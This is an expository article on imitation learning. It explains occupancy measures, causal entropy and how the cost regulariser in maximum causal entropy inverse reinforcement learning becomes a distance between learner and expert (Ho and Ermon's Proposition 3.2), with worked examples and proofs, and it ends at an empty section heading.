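# How the regulariser on the cost function determines what imitation learning recovers

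## Imitation learning, cost functions and occupancy measures

Imitation learning trains an agent, the learner, to behave well using recordings of another agent, the expert, that already does. The learner sees what the expert did but not what it was trying to achieve. One family of methods treats the problem as a game between two players. The first looks for a cost function, which scores behaviour, that gives the expert a lower score than the learner. The second looks for behaviour that scores low under that function. The outcome depends on the cost regulariser, which may let the first player use any cost function, limit it to a small set, or penalise extreme costs. Several well-known imitation algorithms differ mainly in their choice of regulariser.

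Imitation learning is attractive when people can do a task but cannot write down what makes a performance good. Driving is a standard example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because a driver balances many goals at once and few people could say how much weight each one gets. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds cases from outside robotics, such as an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, or a researcher who studies physicians' treatment decisions. Both can record the decisions but not the rewards behind them.

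### The decision process

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. That probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The first state comes from a starting distribution $p_0$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and running one produces a trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$

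A cost function $c(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state-action pair, low where the behaviour is desirable. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and the literature switches between the two freely.) Costs that fall later count for less: a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The expected cost of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

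Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with low expected cost, but it needs access to the cost, which the learner does not have in imitation learning. In the setting of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no reward signal. Any quantity that involves the expert's policy $\pi_E$ must therefore be estimated by averaging over these trajectories. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) takes this average over $M$ trajectories, each cut off after $H$ steps, so the estimate can be wrong because there are too few trajectories or because they stop too soon.

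### The two-room example

A small decision problem shows where the methods differ. The agent begins in a start state with two actions. Action A leads to the left room or the right room with equal probability. Action B always leads to the right room. In either room, the only action is to stay. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert always plays A.

The learner has ten demonstrations, in which the expert ended up on the left 4 times and on the right 6 times. Ten fair coin flips split five and five only about a quarter of the time, so a somewhat uneven sample is expected. The learner's policy is determined by one number $q$, the probability that it plays B.

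The expert chose A in all ten recordings, so a person reading them would attribute the uneven split to luck. But the expert also reached the right room more often than A does on average, and the only way to get there more often is to play B some of the time. Whether a method responds to the expert's choices or to how often the expert reached the right room depends on how it compares the learner with the expert.

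### Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning. It treats each recorded pair $(s_i,a_i)$ as an input and its correct label, and picks the policy that makes the labels most likely by minimising $-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. The objective does not include the transition probabilities, and the method requires no access to the environment (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The usual criticism is that small errors carry the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

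Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is better than the alternatives. To get a policy, one then runs reinforcement learning on that cost. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares this approach with behavioural cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn what the expert's routes have in common, which should be more useful on streets that no demonstration covers.

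The problem has too many solutions. A cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and many other costs also make the expert's policy optimal. In the two-room example, a cost of 1 for playing B makes "always A" the best policy. So does a cost of 1 for every step in the right room, since the total discounted cost is then 4.5 for "always A" and 9 for "always B". If the doors were moved so that B always led left, A would still be best under the first cost, but B would be best under the second. No number of demonstrations from the original building could distinguish the two costs. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguities from harmful ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, but other differences do change it, perhaps only in states the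 expert never visited.

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs more than data, because showing that the expert does better than the alternatives requires knowing where other policies would have led and what they would have cost. The learner therefore needs either the transition probabilities or an environment in which it can try policies out. In the offline version, which Kang treats, the method has to learn about the environment from logged transitions, so the log must record the state that followed each action.

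### Occupancy measures

Much of the theory gets simpler when one stops describing a policy by its action probabilities and describes it by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Let $v_t(s,a)$ be the chance that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Then

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(v_0(s,a)+\gamma\,v_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,v_2(s,a)+\cdots\big).$$

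The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention. Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, so their occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at a discount of 0.9. The two conventions differ only by this constant factor, but it is easy to introduce an error by mixing them. If a run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair visited.

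In the two-room example, the agent is in the start state only at step 0, which has weight 0.1. It then stays in one of the two rooms for all later steps, which have a total weight of 0.9. A learner that plays B with probability $q$ reaches the left room with probability $0.5(1-q)$ and the right room with probability $0.5(1+q)$. The table compares the learner's occupancy with the expert's and with the estimate from the ten demonstrations.

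| | start, A | start, B | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | $0.1(1-q)$ | $0.1q$ | $0.45(1-q)$ | $0.45(1+q)$ |
| Expert's true policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ten demonstrations | 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The reason for the change of description is what it does to expected cost. Swap the order of summation in the definition, collecting all visits to the same pair, and the expected cost becomes

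$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

This is linear in $\rho_\pi$ because each pair contributes its frequency times its cost. Expected cost is usually not linear in the action probabilities. For example, in a corridor with two doors, a policy that opens each door with probability $p$ reaches the far end with probability $p^2$. If the only cost is at the far end, the expected cost is quadratic in $p$, and corridors with more doors give higher powers. The two-room example doesn't show this because it has only one real decision.

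Linearity carries over to comparisons. The learner's expected cost minus the expert's is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big).$$

For any cost function, the difference between the two agents' expected costs depends only on the difference between their occupancies. Some cost function therefore gives the agents different expected costs exactly when their occupancies differ at one or more state-action pairs.

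### Which occupancy measures are possible

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot be in a room more often than it enters and stays there. The exact condition is a balance equation for each state, together with the requirement that no entry be negative:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \rho(s,a)\ge 0.$$

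The left side is the total time spent in state $s$. The right side adds the contributions from starting in $s$ and from arriving there from an earlier state-action pair. Zhu and colleagues interpret the equation as conservation of mass, while Syed and colleagues use the older name, Bellman flow constraints.

The two-room example has three equations. The start state requires the first two entries to sum to 0.1. The left room requires $\rho(\text{left}) = 0.9\,[0.5\,\rho(\text{start},A)+\rho(\text{left})]$, which rearranges to $\rho(\text{left}) = 4.5\,\rho(\text{start},A)$. The right room requires $\rho(\text{right}) = 4.5\,\rho(\text{start},A)+9\,\rho(\text{start},B)$. Three equations in four unknowns leave one degree of freedom, $q$. The row for the ten demonstrations violates the second equation, because $\rho(\text{start},A) = 0.1$ requires $\rho(\text{left}) = 0.45$ and the row has 0.36.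 No policy, including the one that produced the data, has that occupancy measure.

Syed and colleagues prove that the constraints are sufficient as well as necessary. If $\rho$ satisfies them, it is the occupancy measure of the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')},$$

and every policy arises from its own occupancy measure in this way. Their proof goes by way of a stricter system of equations. Fix a policy $\pi$, and require each single entry $\rho(s,a)$ to equal $\pi(a\mid s)$ times the right-hand side of the balance equation. The true occupancy measure of $\pi$ solves this system, as one checks by substituting the definition. It is also the only solution. Syed and colleagues get this from a property of the system's matrix (strict diagonal dominance), but there is a direct way to see it. The difference between two solutions would have to equal $\gamma$ times itself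 after one step of the dynamics. A step moves mass around without creating any, so the total size of the difference would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which forces it to zero. Now take any $\rho$ that satisfies the flow constraints and read off a policy by the formula above. That $\rho$ solves the stricter system for that policy, so it must be the policy's occupancy measure.

Zhu and colleagues make explicit that the formula recovers the policy only in states with positive occupancy. In states the agent never visits, the fraction is zero over zero, and two policies that differ only in those states have the same occupancy measure. The correspondence is therefore one-to-one only if such policies are treated as the same.

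Because the constraints are linear, the valid occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two valid measures is also valid. Syed and colleagues applied this to apprenticeship algorithms that output a lottery over several policies, in which one policy is drawn at the start and followed from then on. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures with the lottery's weights, then recovering the corresponding policy, gives a single ordinary policy with exactly the same expected cost as the lottery. Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not generally preserve the expected cost. Convexity matters even more in what follows, because it allows a minimum over policies and a maximum over costs to be swapped.

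### Causal entropy

Linear objectives have a drawback: they often have ties, and the zero cost ties everything. The standard remedy is to reward the policy for randomness. The randomness of the choice a policy makes in a single state is the entropy $h_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$. The discounted causal entropy adds this up over the states the agent passes through, with later states counting for less:

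$$H(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s}\rho_\pi(s)\,h_\pi(s),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the occupancy of state $s$ with all its actions taken together.

The entropy $H$ of a policy is zero if the policy never randomises and largest if it chooses all actions with equal probability. The occupancy measure determines the action probabilities, so $H$ is a function of occupancy alone. Ho and Ermon show that this function is strictly concave, so for any fixed cost, exactly one occupancy measure gives the best combination of low cost and high entropy.

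"Causal" refers to the information the agent has when it acts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the principle for settings in which the environment reveals its states one at a time, so a future state cannot influence an earlier action. Each term therefore conditions only on the present and past. The alternative, the entropy of the whole trajectory, also counts the randomness of the environment, and Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In the two-room example, causal entropy is highest at $q=0.5$, an even choice between A and B. Trajectory entropy, with the same discounting, also counts the coin flip behind A, so it is highest at about $q=0.35$, which favours A.

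Entropy also allows for imperfect experts. Ziebart and colleagues observe that usually no optimal policy reproduces the averages found in real demonstrations, while many random policies do, and the entropy criterion picks one of them. They tested this on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering as demonstrations. An earlier method that assumed optimal behaviour learned a cost whose best controller performed poorly, while the controller from the maximum causal entropy cost outperformed the demonstrations. The experiment favours the method, because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, and for costs of that form matching the demonstrator's averages guarantees a controller at least as good as the demonstrator.

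### The objective

With a cost in hand, the entropy-regularised version of reinforcement learning is

$$\mathrm{RL}(c) = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c].$$

The policy that solves it plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{-Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the same policy, minus the entropy of the policy's later choices. Actions with lower $Q$ are more likely, but every action has positive probability. In the two rooms, a cost of 1 for playing B and 0 for everything else gives $q = 1/(1+e)$, about 0.27. Increasing the cost of B to 5 lowers $q$ to below 0.01, but $q$ reaches the expert's value of zero only in the limit of infinite cost.

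Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning wraps a search for the cost around this problem. In words: find the cost function under which the expert does best relative to the strongest policy anyone could put up against it, where that rival also gets credit for its randomness. In symbols, with $\mathcal{C}$ the set of permitted cost functions,

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\Big(\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c].$$

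A good cost function makes the bracket large, so that even the best alternative policy has a high cost, and keeps the last term small, so that the expert has a low cost. In practice, the last term is the average cost over the recordings. This is the game from the opening paragraph, with the cost function and the policy as the two players.

Inverse reinforcement learning outputs a cost function, but Ho and Ermon note that people often want a policy, and that they judge many of these algorithms by the actions the learned costs lead to. Ho and Ermon therefore asked how the policy obtained by running reinforcement learning on the learned cost relates to the expert's. They let the class of costs $\mathcal{C}$ contain every function of state and action, so that nothing limits how the cost may explain the expert. With so large a class and only a few demonstrations, the search can easily overfit,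 so they subtract a convex penalty $\psi(c)$, the cost regulariser, from the objective. They introduced it to guard against overfitting, but a duality argument shows that it also determines how the returned policy's occupancy measure compares with the expert's.

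## How a regulariser on the cost becomes a distance from the expert

With the penalty included, inverse reinforcement learning solves

$$\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\max_{c}\; -\psi(c)+\Big(\min_\pi\,-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c],$$

where $c$ ranges over every function of state and action. The regulariser may take the value $+\infty$, which rules a cost function out altogether. Let $\tilde c$ be a cost that solves this problem. Proposition 3.2 of Ho and Ermon identifies the policy that reinforcement learning then finds:

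$$\mathrm{RL}(\tilde c)=\arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}).$$

The right-hand side contains no cost function, only $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$, which maps the difference between the two occupancies to a single number. Anyone who only wants the policy can therefore minimise the right-hand side directly, without searching for a cost.

Multiplying the whole objective by $1-\gamma$ cancels the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the expected cost without changing the solutions, so from here on $H$ and $\psi$ stand for $1-\gamma$ times their earlier values.

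### The convex conjugate

Write $x$ for the learner's occupancy minus the expert's, so that $x(s,a)$ is positive where the learner goes too often. The conjugate is

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_{c}\;\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big).$$

The sum is the extra cost that the learner incurs, compared with the expert, under the cost function $c$. The player who picks the cost gains that amount and pays $\psi(c)$ for the choice, and $\psi^*(x)$ is the best net result available. (The supremum is the maximum, or the limiting value if no single cost reaches it.)

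With a constant regulariser, $\psi(c)=k$, the sum is zero for every cost if $x$ is zero everywhere, so $\psi^*(0)=-k$. If $x$ is 0.01 at a single pair, a cost of 100 there adds 1 to the sum, and a cost of a million adds 10,000. The sum has no upper bound, so any mismatch, however small, has an infinite penalty.

An indicator regulariser is zero for costs in a class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite outside it. Costs outside the class can never win, so

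$$\psi^*(x)=\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

the largest excess cost that any member of the class can assign to the learner. Suppose the class contains every cost between $-B$ and $B$. The best choice is $B$ wherever $x$ is positive and $-B$ wherever it is negative, which gives $B\sum|x(s,a)|$. The penalty on a mismatch is now finite, and halving $B$ halves it.

For a quadratic regulariser, $\psi(c)=\alpha\sum c(s,a)^2$, we can maximise $xc-\alpha c^2$ separately for each state-action pair. This is a parabola in $c$ that peaks at $c=x/(2\alpha)$ with height $x^2/(4\alpha)$, so $\psi^*(x)=\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum x(s,a)^2$. At $\alpha=1$, a mismatch of 0.01 now adds 0.000025 to $\psi^*$. If the penalty weights each pair by how often the expert visits it, $\psi(c)=\alpha\sum\rho_{\pi_E}c^2$, the same calculation gives $\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum x^2/\rho_{\pi_E}$. This is the chi-squared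 distance, as listed in *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), divided by $4\alpha$.

Because $\psi$ enters the definition of $\psi^*$ with a minus sign, raising $\psi$ for some costs can lower $\psi^*$ but never raise it. Tighter limits on the cost therefore make the comparison with the expert looser. If the cost has no limits, any difference from the expert makes $\psi^*$ infinite.

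$\psi^*$ can be negative, so it is only loosely a "distance". Suppose the class contains only one cost, which is 1 for playing B and 0 otherwise. Then $\psi^*$ is the learner's frequency of B minus the expert's, which is negative if the learner plays B less often. Minimising it encourages the learner to achieve a lower cost than the expert rather than to resemble the expert. An indicator regulariser avoids this if its class contains $-c$ whenever it contains $c$, because the differences in expected cost between learner and expert under $c$ and $-c$ have opposite signs, so the larger is never negative.

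### The proof

The proof puts both procedures into one function of an occupancy measure and a cost:

$$L(\rho,c)=-H(\rho)-\psi(c)+\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

Policies correspond to points in the set $\mathcal{D}$ of valid occupancy measures, so we can search over $\mathcal{D}$ instead of over policies. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost $\tilde c$ that maximises $\min_\rho L(\rho,c)$. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde c$ then finds the occupancy $\tilde\rho$ that minimises $L(\rho,\tilde c)$, since $\psi(\tilde c)$ and the expert's cost do not depend on $\rho$.

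Now reverse the order, fixing $\rho$ and maximising over costs first. By the definition of the conjugate,

$$\max_c L(\rho,c)=-H(\rho)+\psi^*(\rho-\rho_{\pi_E}),$$

which is the objective in the theorem. Call its minimiser $\rho_M$. What remains is to show that $\tilde\rho=\rho_M$, in other words that the order of play makes no difference to the policy.

This is possible because $L$ is concave in $c$ and strictly convex in $\rho$. With $\rho$ fixed, $L$ is a linear function of the cost minus a convex one, so it is concave in $c$. With $c$ fixed, it is a linear function of occupancy minus the entropy, which is strictly concave, so $L$ is strictly convex in $\rho$. Ho and Ermon derive the strictness from the log-sum inequality, but it can also be seen by averaging two occupancy measures. In a state that both policies visit, an observer of the averaged agent is unsure which action comes next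 and which of the two policies it comes from. The entropy of the average is therefore higher than the average of the two entropies, unless the policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every such state. In that case, they agree from the start onwards and have the same occupancy measure.

In any game of this kind, the player who moves last does at least as well as the one who moves first, so $\max_c\min_\rho L\le\min_\rho\max_c L$. By a minimax theorem, the two sides are equal if $L$ is convex in one argument and concave in the other, and at least one of the two sets is closed and bounded. The set $\mathcal{D}$ is closed and bounded because its members have entries between 0 and 1 that satisfy a finite list of linear equations, so it doesn't matter that the set of costs is unbounded. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained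 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, swap the maximum and minimum in the same way, using Sion's version of the theorem.

The rest is a chain of comparisons:

$$L(\rho_M,\tilde c)\;\le\;\max_c L(\rho_M,c)\;=\;\min_\rho\max_c L\;=\;\max_c\min_\rho L\;=\;\min_\rho L(\rho,\tilde c)\;\le\;L(\rho_M,\tilde c).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. In particular, $L(\rho_M,\tilde c)=\min_\rho L(\rho,\tilde c)$, so $\rho_M$ is a best response to $\tilde c$. By definition, $\tilde\rho$ is too. Since $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$ is strictly convex, it has only one minimiser, so $\rho_M=\tilde\rho$ and their policies are the same.

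Only the last step needs strict convexity. Without the entropy term, that step would fail, because the zero cost, which makes all policies equally good, could then solve the inverse problem. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also points out that the entropy term makes the policy unique, but the cost need not be. For example, if $\psi$ is constant, adding 5 to every entry of $c$ leaves $L$ unchanged. To make the cost unique too, Garg and colleagues require $\psi$ to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.

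### How entropy moves the learner away from the expert

The two terms in the theorem's objective usually have different optima. This happens even in a problem with one state and two actions. The agent never leaves the state, so its occupancy measure is its action probabilities. The expert plays the first action with probability 0.9 and the learner plays it with probability $p$. The regulariser is the squared penalty weighted by expert data, $\psi(c)=\alpha(0.9\,c_1^2+0.1\,c_2^2)$.

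The mismatch is $p-0.9$ for the first action and $0.9-p$ for the second. Its conjugate penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4\alpha}\left(\frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.9}+\frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.1}\right)=\frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.36\,\alpha}.$$

Subtracting the entropy and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9-p}{0.18\,\alpha}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side falls as $p$ grows and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.9. The table lists this solution for several values of $\alpha$, along with how much higher the recovered cost is for the second action than for the first.

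| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Learner's probability of the first action | Cost gap between the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.866 | 1.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.896 | 2.15 |
| towards 0 | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The last column explains the others. An entropy-regularised learner in this problem plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, so it needs a cost gap of $\log 9$, about 2.20, to play the first action nine times in ten. The cost that achieves the maximum in the conjugate is $x/(2\alpha\rho_{\pi_E})$, which is proportional to the remaining mismatch. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, both actions would have zero cost and it would play each half the time. The learner therefore has to keep some mismatch with the expert to maintain the cost gap. When $\alpha$ is small, a small mismatch produces a large cost.

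Without the entropy term, the minimiser is $p = 0.9$ at every value of $\alpha$, because $(p-0.9)^2$ is smallest there. So in this example, the entropy moves the learner away from a perfectly known expert, and the penalty on the cost limits how far.

Many implementations multiply the entropy by a weight $\lambda$. Dividing the objective by $\lambda$ shows that only the product $\alpha\lambda$ affects the policy here: $\alpha=1$ with $\lambda=0.1$ gives 0.866, just as $\alpha=0.1$ with $\lambda=1$ does. Something similar holds for any regulariser, since $\psi^*(x)/\lambda$ is the conjugate of $\psi(\lambda c)/\lambda$. For a class of allowed costs, this means that halving the entropy weight has the same effect on the policy as doubling every cost in the class. Ho and Ermon use this to recover the older apprenticeship objective, which has no entropy term, by scaling the class up without limit.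 (Readers of Garg and colleagues should check which $\alpha$ is meant. The main text uses the penalty $\alpha r^2$, as here, while an appendix uses $r^2/(4\alpha)$, so that a larger $\alpha$ there gives closer matching.)

The experiments give the entropy term only modest support. Ho and Ermon tested nine control tasks and set $\lambda$ to zero in eight of them, which removes the guarantee of a unique policy. The exception was Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, the average score was −67 without entropy, −32 at $\lambda=0.001$ and −47 at $\lambda=0.01$, against about −4 for the expert. They found the improvement from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=0.001$ statistically significant. With eleven demonstrations, the version without entropy scored slightly better on average than the other two.

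Entropy can also destabilise training when the cost is a classifier that learns to tell the policy from the expert. *Situated GAIL* (2019) explains that a very random policy is easy to distinguish from the expert, so the classifier can become too strong relative to the policy early in training. The paper therefore uses a coefficient that keeps the entropy term weak at first and strengthens it later.

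### Cost penalties, policy penalties and weight decay

"Regularisation" in an imitation algorithm can refer to at least three things, which play different roles in Proposition 3.2. One is the cost regulariser $\psi$, which acts on the cost function and affects the policy through its conjugate. Another is entropy, which acts on the policy directly and favours randomness whatever the expert did.

A more general policy penalty replaces entropy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the learner's action probabilities differ from the reference's. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* and note that a uniform reference gives back the entropy term up to a constant. The reference could instead be a policy already trained by behavioural cloning. In the one-state problem at $\alpha=1$, a uniform reference leaves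 the learner at 0.725, while a reference that plays the first action with probability 0.8 moves it to about 0.845. A reference equal to the expert would give 0.9 for any $\alpha$.

Zhou and colleagues pair this with a squared penalty on the reward, averaged over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits. Their regulariser therefore changes with the policy, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed $\psi$. The saddle-point argument still works because, for a fixed reward, the additional term is linear in the learner's occupancy. In their analysis, the curvature of the reward penalty controls errors from estimating the expert and the learner from samples, and the curvature of the policy penalty controls planning errors. They also warn that a squared penalty keeps rewards small but need not make them smooth, so two nearly identical states can still have quite different rewards.

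Weight decay penalises the squared parameters of a neural network, not the squared cost that the network outputs. In a network without bias terms whose rectified linear units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can change the weight decay but leaves the cost the same. One could define $\psi(c)$ as the smallest decay of any parameter setting that produces $c$, but for a network of fixed size this function is not convex in general, so the theorem does not cover it.

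Costs that are linear in features are an exception. If $c=\sum_i w_i f_i$, then a weight-decay term $\beta\sum_i w_i^2$ defines a convex regulariser on costs, which is infinite for any cost that is not a linear combination of the features. Its conjugate is $\frac{1}{4\beta}$ times the squared distance between the feature averages of the learner and the expert. In this case, weight decay therefore determines how strictly the learner has to match the expert, just as $\alpha$ does above.

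### What the theorem assumes

The proof does not require the expert to be optimal, or even good, because the expert enters $L$ only through a linear term, where any fixed vector could replace $\rho_{\pi_E}$. The proof does rely on other assumptions, and most practical systems violate several of them.

Ho and Ermon assume finite state and action sets to make compactness easy to establish, but their experiments use continuous control tasks. This gap between the theory and the experiments is mostly technical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 work on fast rates treats the entropy-regularised game for very general state and action spaces, with a finite number of steps and bounded rewards.

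The search runs over every cost function of state and action, restricted only by a convex $\psi$. If a network represents the cost, its architecture also restricts the search. This amounts to adding an indicator regulariser for the set of functions the network can compute, which is convex only if that set is convex. For a network of fixed size, the set is generally not convex, because computing the average of two functions in it may require a larger network.

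A small example shows the harm. There is one state with two actions, and the expert plays each action half the time. The class contains only two costs, one that assigns 1 to the first action and 0 to the second, and one that does the reverse. A learner that must do well under both costs at once plays 50–50, like the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning must instead select one cost, and reinforcement learning on that cost gives the lower-cost action a probability of 0.73, so the two procedures disagree. If the class also contained the average of the two costs, which assigns 0.5 to each action, inverse reinforcement learning would select that average and the learner would again play 50–50.

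Ho and Ermon consider convexity a mild requirement because $\psi$ has to be convex only in the values of the cost, not in the parameters of a model. This is a fair defence of the regularisers themselves, but the set of cost functions that a particular network can represent need not be convex. The same is true of the set of occupancy measures that a policy network can produce.

The chain of equalities holds for exact maxima and minima. Adversarial methods usually alternate small gradient steps on the cost and the policy, and with neural networks neither is guaranteed to reach even its best response to the other. The theorem therefore describes the solution that training is meant to reach, but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

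The proof assumes that some cost $\tilde c$ achieves the maximum, but sometimes none does. In the two-room example, take a constant regulariser and give the learner the expert's true occupancy. If B has cost $k$, the inverse problem's objective is $-0.1\log(1+e^{-k})$, which increases towards zero as $k$ grows but never reaches it. The 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that, in general, under entropy regularisation, no finite reward makes a policy optimal if it never plays some available action in a state it visits. The matching problem on the right-hand side of the theorem still has a solution, "always A", but no cost function makes it optimal. Penalties averaged over expert data don't fix this, because they don't penalise costs at pairs the expert never visits, so the cost of B can still grow without limit.

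The theorem assumes a known expert occupancy $\rho_{\pi_E}$, but in practice the learner has an estimate from recordings. The theorem holds for any fixed vector in place of $\rho_{\pi_E}$, including this estimate, as long as a best cost exists. The learner then gets close to the recordings, and $\psi^*$ determines how much of their sampling error it copies. In the two-room example, no policy has the occupancy estimated from the ten demonstrations, so under a constant regulariser every policy has an infinite penalty.

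## No regularisation: exact matching, and why it fails on samples

With a constant regulariser, $\psi^*$ is infinite unless the learner's occupancy equals the expert's at every state-action pair, so Proposition 3.2 allows only one policy. Ho and Ermon state this separately as Corollary 3.2.1. If $\psi$ is constant, $\tilde c$ solves the inverse problem, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that reinforcement learning finds for $\tilde c$, then

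$$\rho_{\tilde\pi}=\rho_{\pi_E}.$$

In the one-state problem, entropy pulled the learner away from the expert. It can't do so here, because any occupancy other than the expert's has an infinite penalty. The learner's expected cost therefore equals the expert's under every cost function, including the unknown true one. Despite this strong guarantee, Ho and Ermon call the resulting algorithm "intractable in large environments" and move on to other regularisers. That phrase covers several problems, some of which also occur in small environments.

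### Costs as Lagrange multipliers

The corollary follows from Proposition 3.2, but Ho and Ermon also prove it directly, and their proof shows what the cost function does. It starts from a problem with no cost in it:

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{D}}\;-H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(s,a)=\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a.$$

This is an odd optimisation problem, since only one point satisfies the constraints and there is nothing left to minimise. Its Lagrangian is more useful. To form it, give each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of violation, and add the priced violations to the objective:

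$$L(\rho,c)=-H(\rho)+\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big).$$

The multiplier for the pair $(s,a)$ is its cost $c(s,a)$. The dual problem maximises $\min_\rho L(\rho,c)$ over the multipliers, which is inverse reinforcement learning without a regulariser. Let $\tilde c$ be a solution of the dual. By the same convexity argument as in the proof of Proposition 3.2, the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and the constrained problem's solution, $\rho_{\pi_E}$, is the only occupancy that minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$.

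If the expert plays every action with positive probability, the cost function $c(s,a)=-\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ makes $\pi_E$ optimal. Under this function, the average cost of following $\pi_E$ equals the policy's entropy. Future costs and the entropy bonus therefore cancel, so $Q(s,a)=-\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and the optimal policy, which is proportional to $e^{-Q}$, is $\pi_E$. For the expert that played its first action nine times in ten, the two actions have costs of 0.105 and 2.303, which differ by $\log 9$.

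Other prices work too. For any function $\eta$ of the state, we can add

$$\eta(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s')$$

to the cost. Over a whole run, the expected discounted sum of these terms collapses to the average of $\eta$ over starting states, which no policy can change. The literature calls this potential shaping, and the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cites earlier proofs that it accounts for all the remaining ambiguity under entropy regularisation.

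In the two-room example, shaping turns a cost of $k$ for every step in the right room into a single cost of $4.5k$ for playing B. Exact matching therefore cannot distinguish between these two explanations of the expert's behaviour, although they make different actions optimal once the doors move. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, with unrestricted rewards and more than one state, rewards recovered from the same expert can lead to different behaviour after an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities.

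### Inverse reinforcement learning as dual ascent

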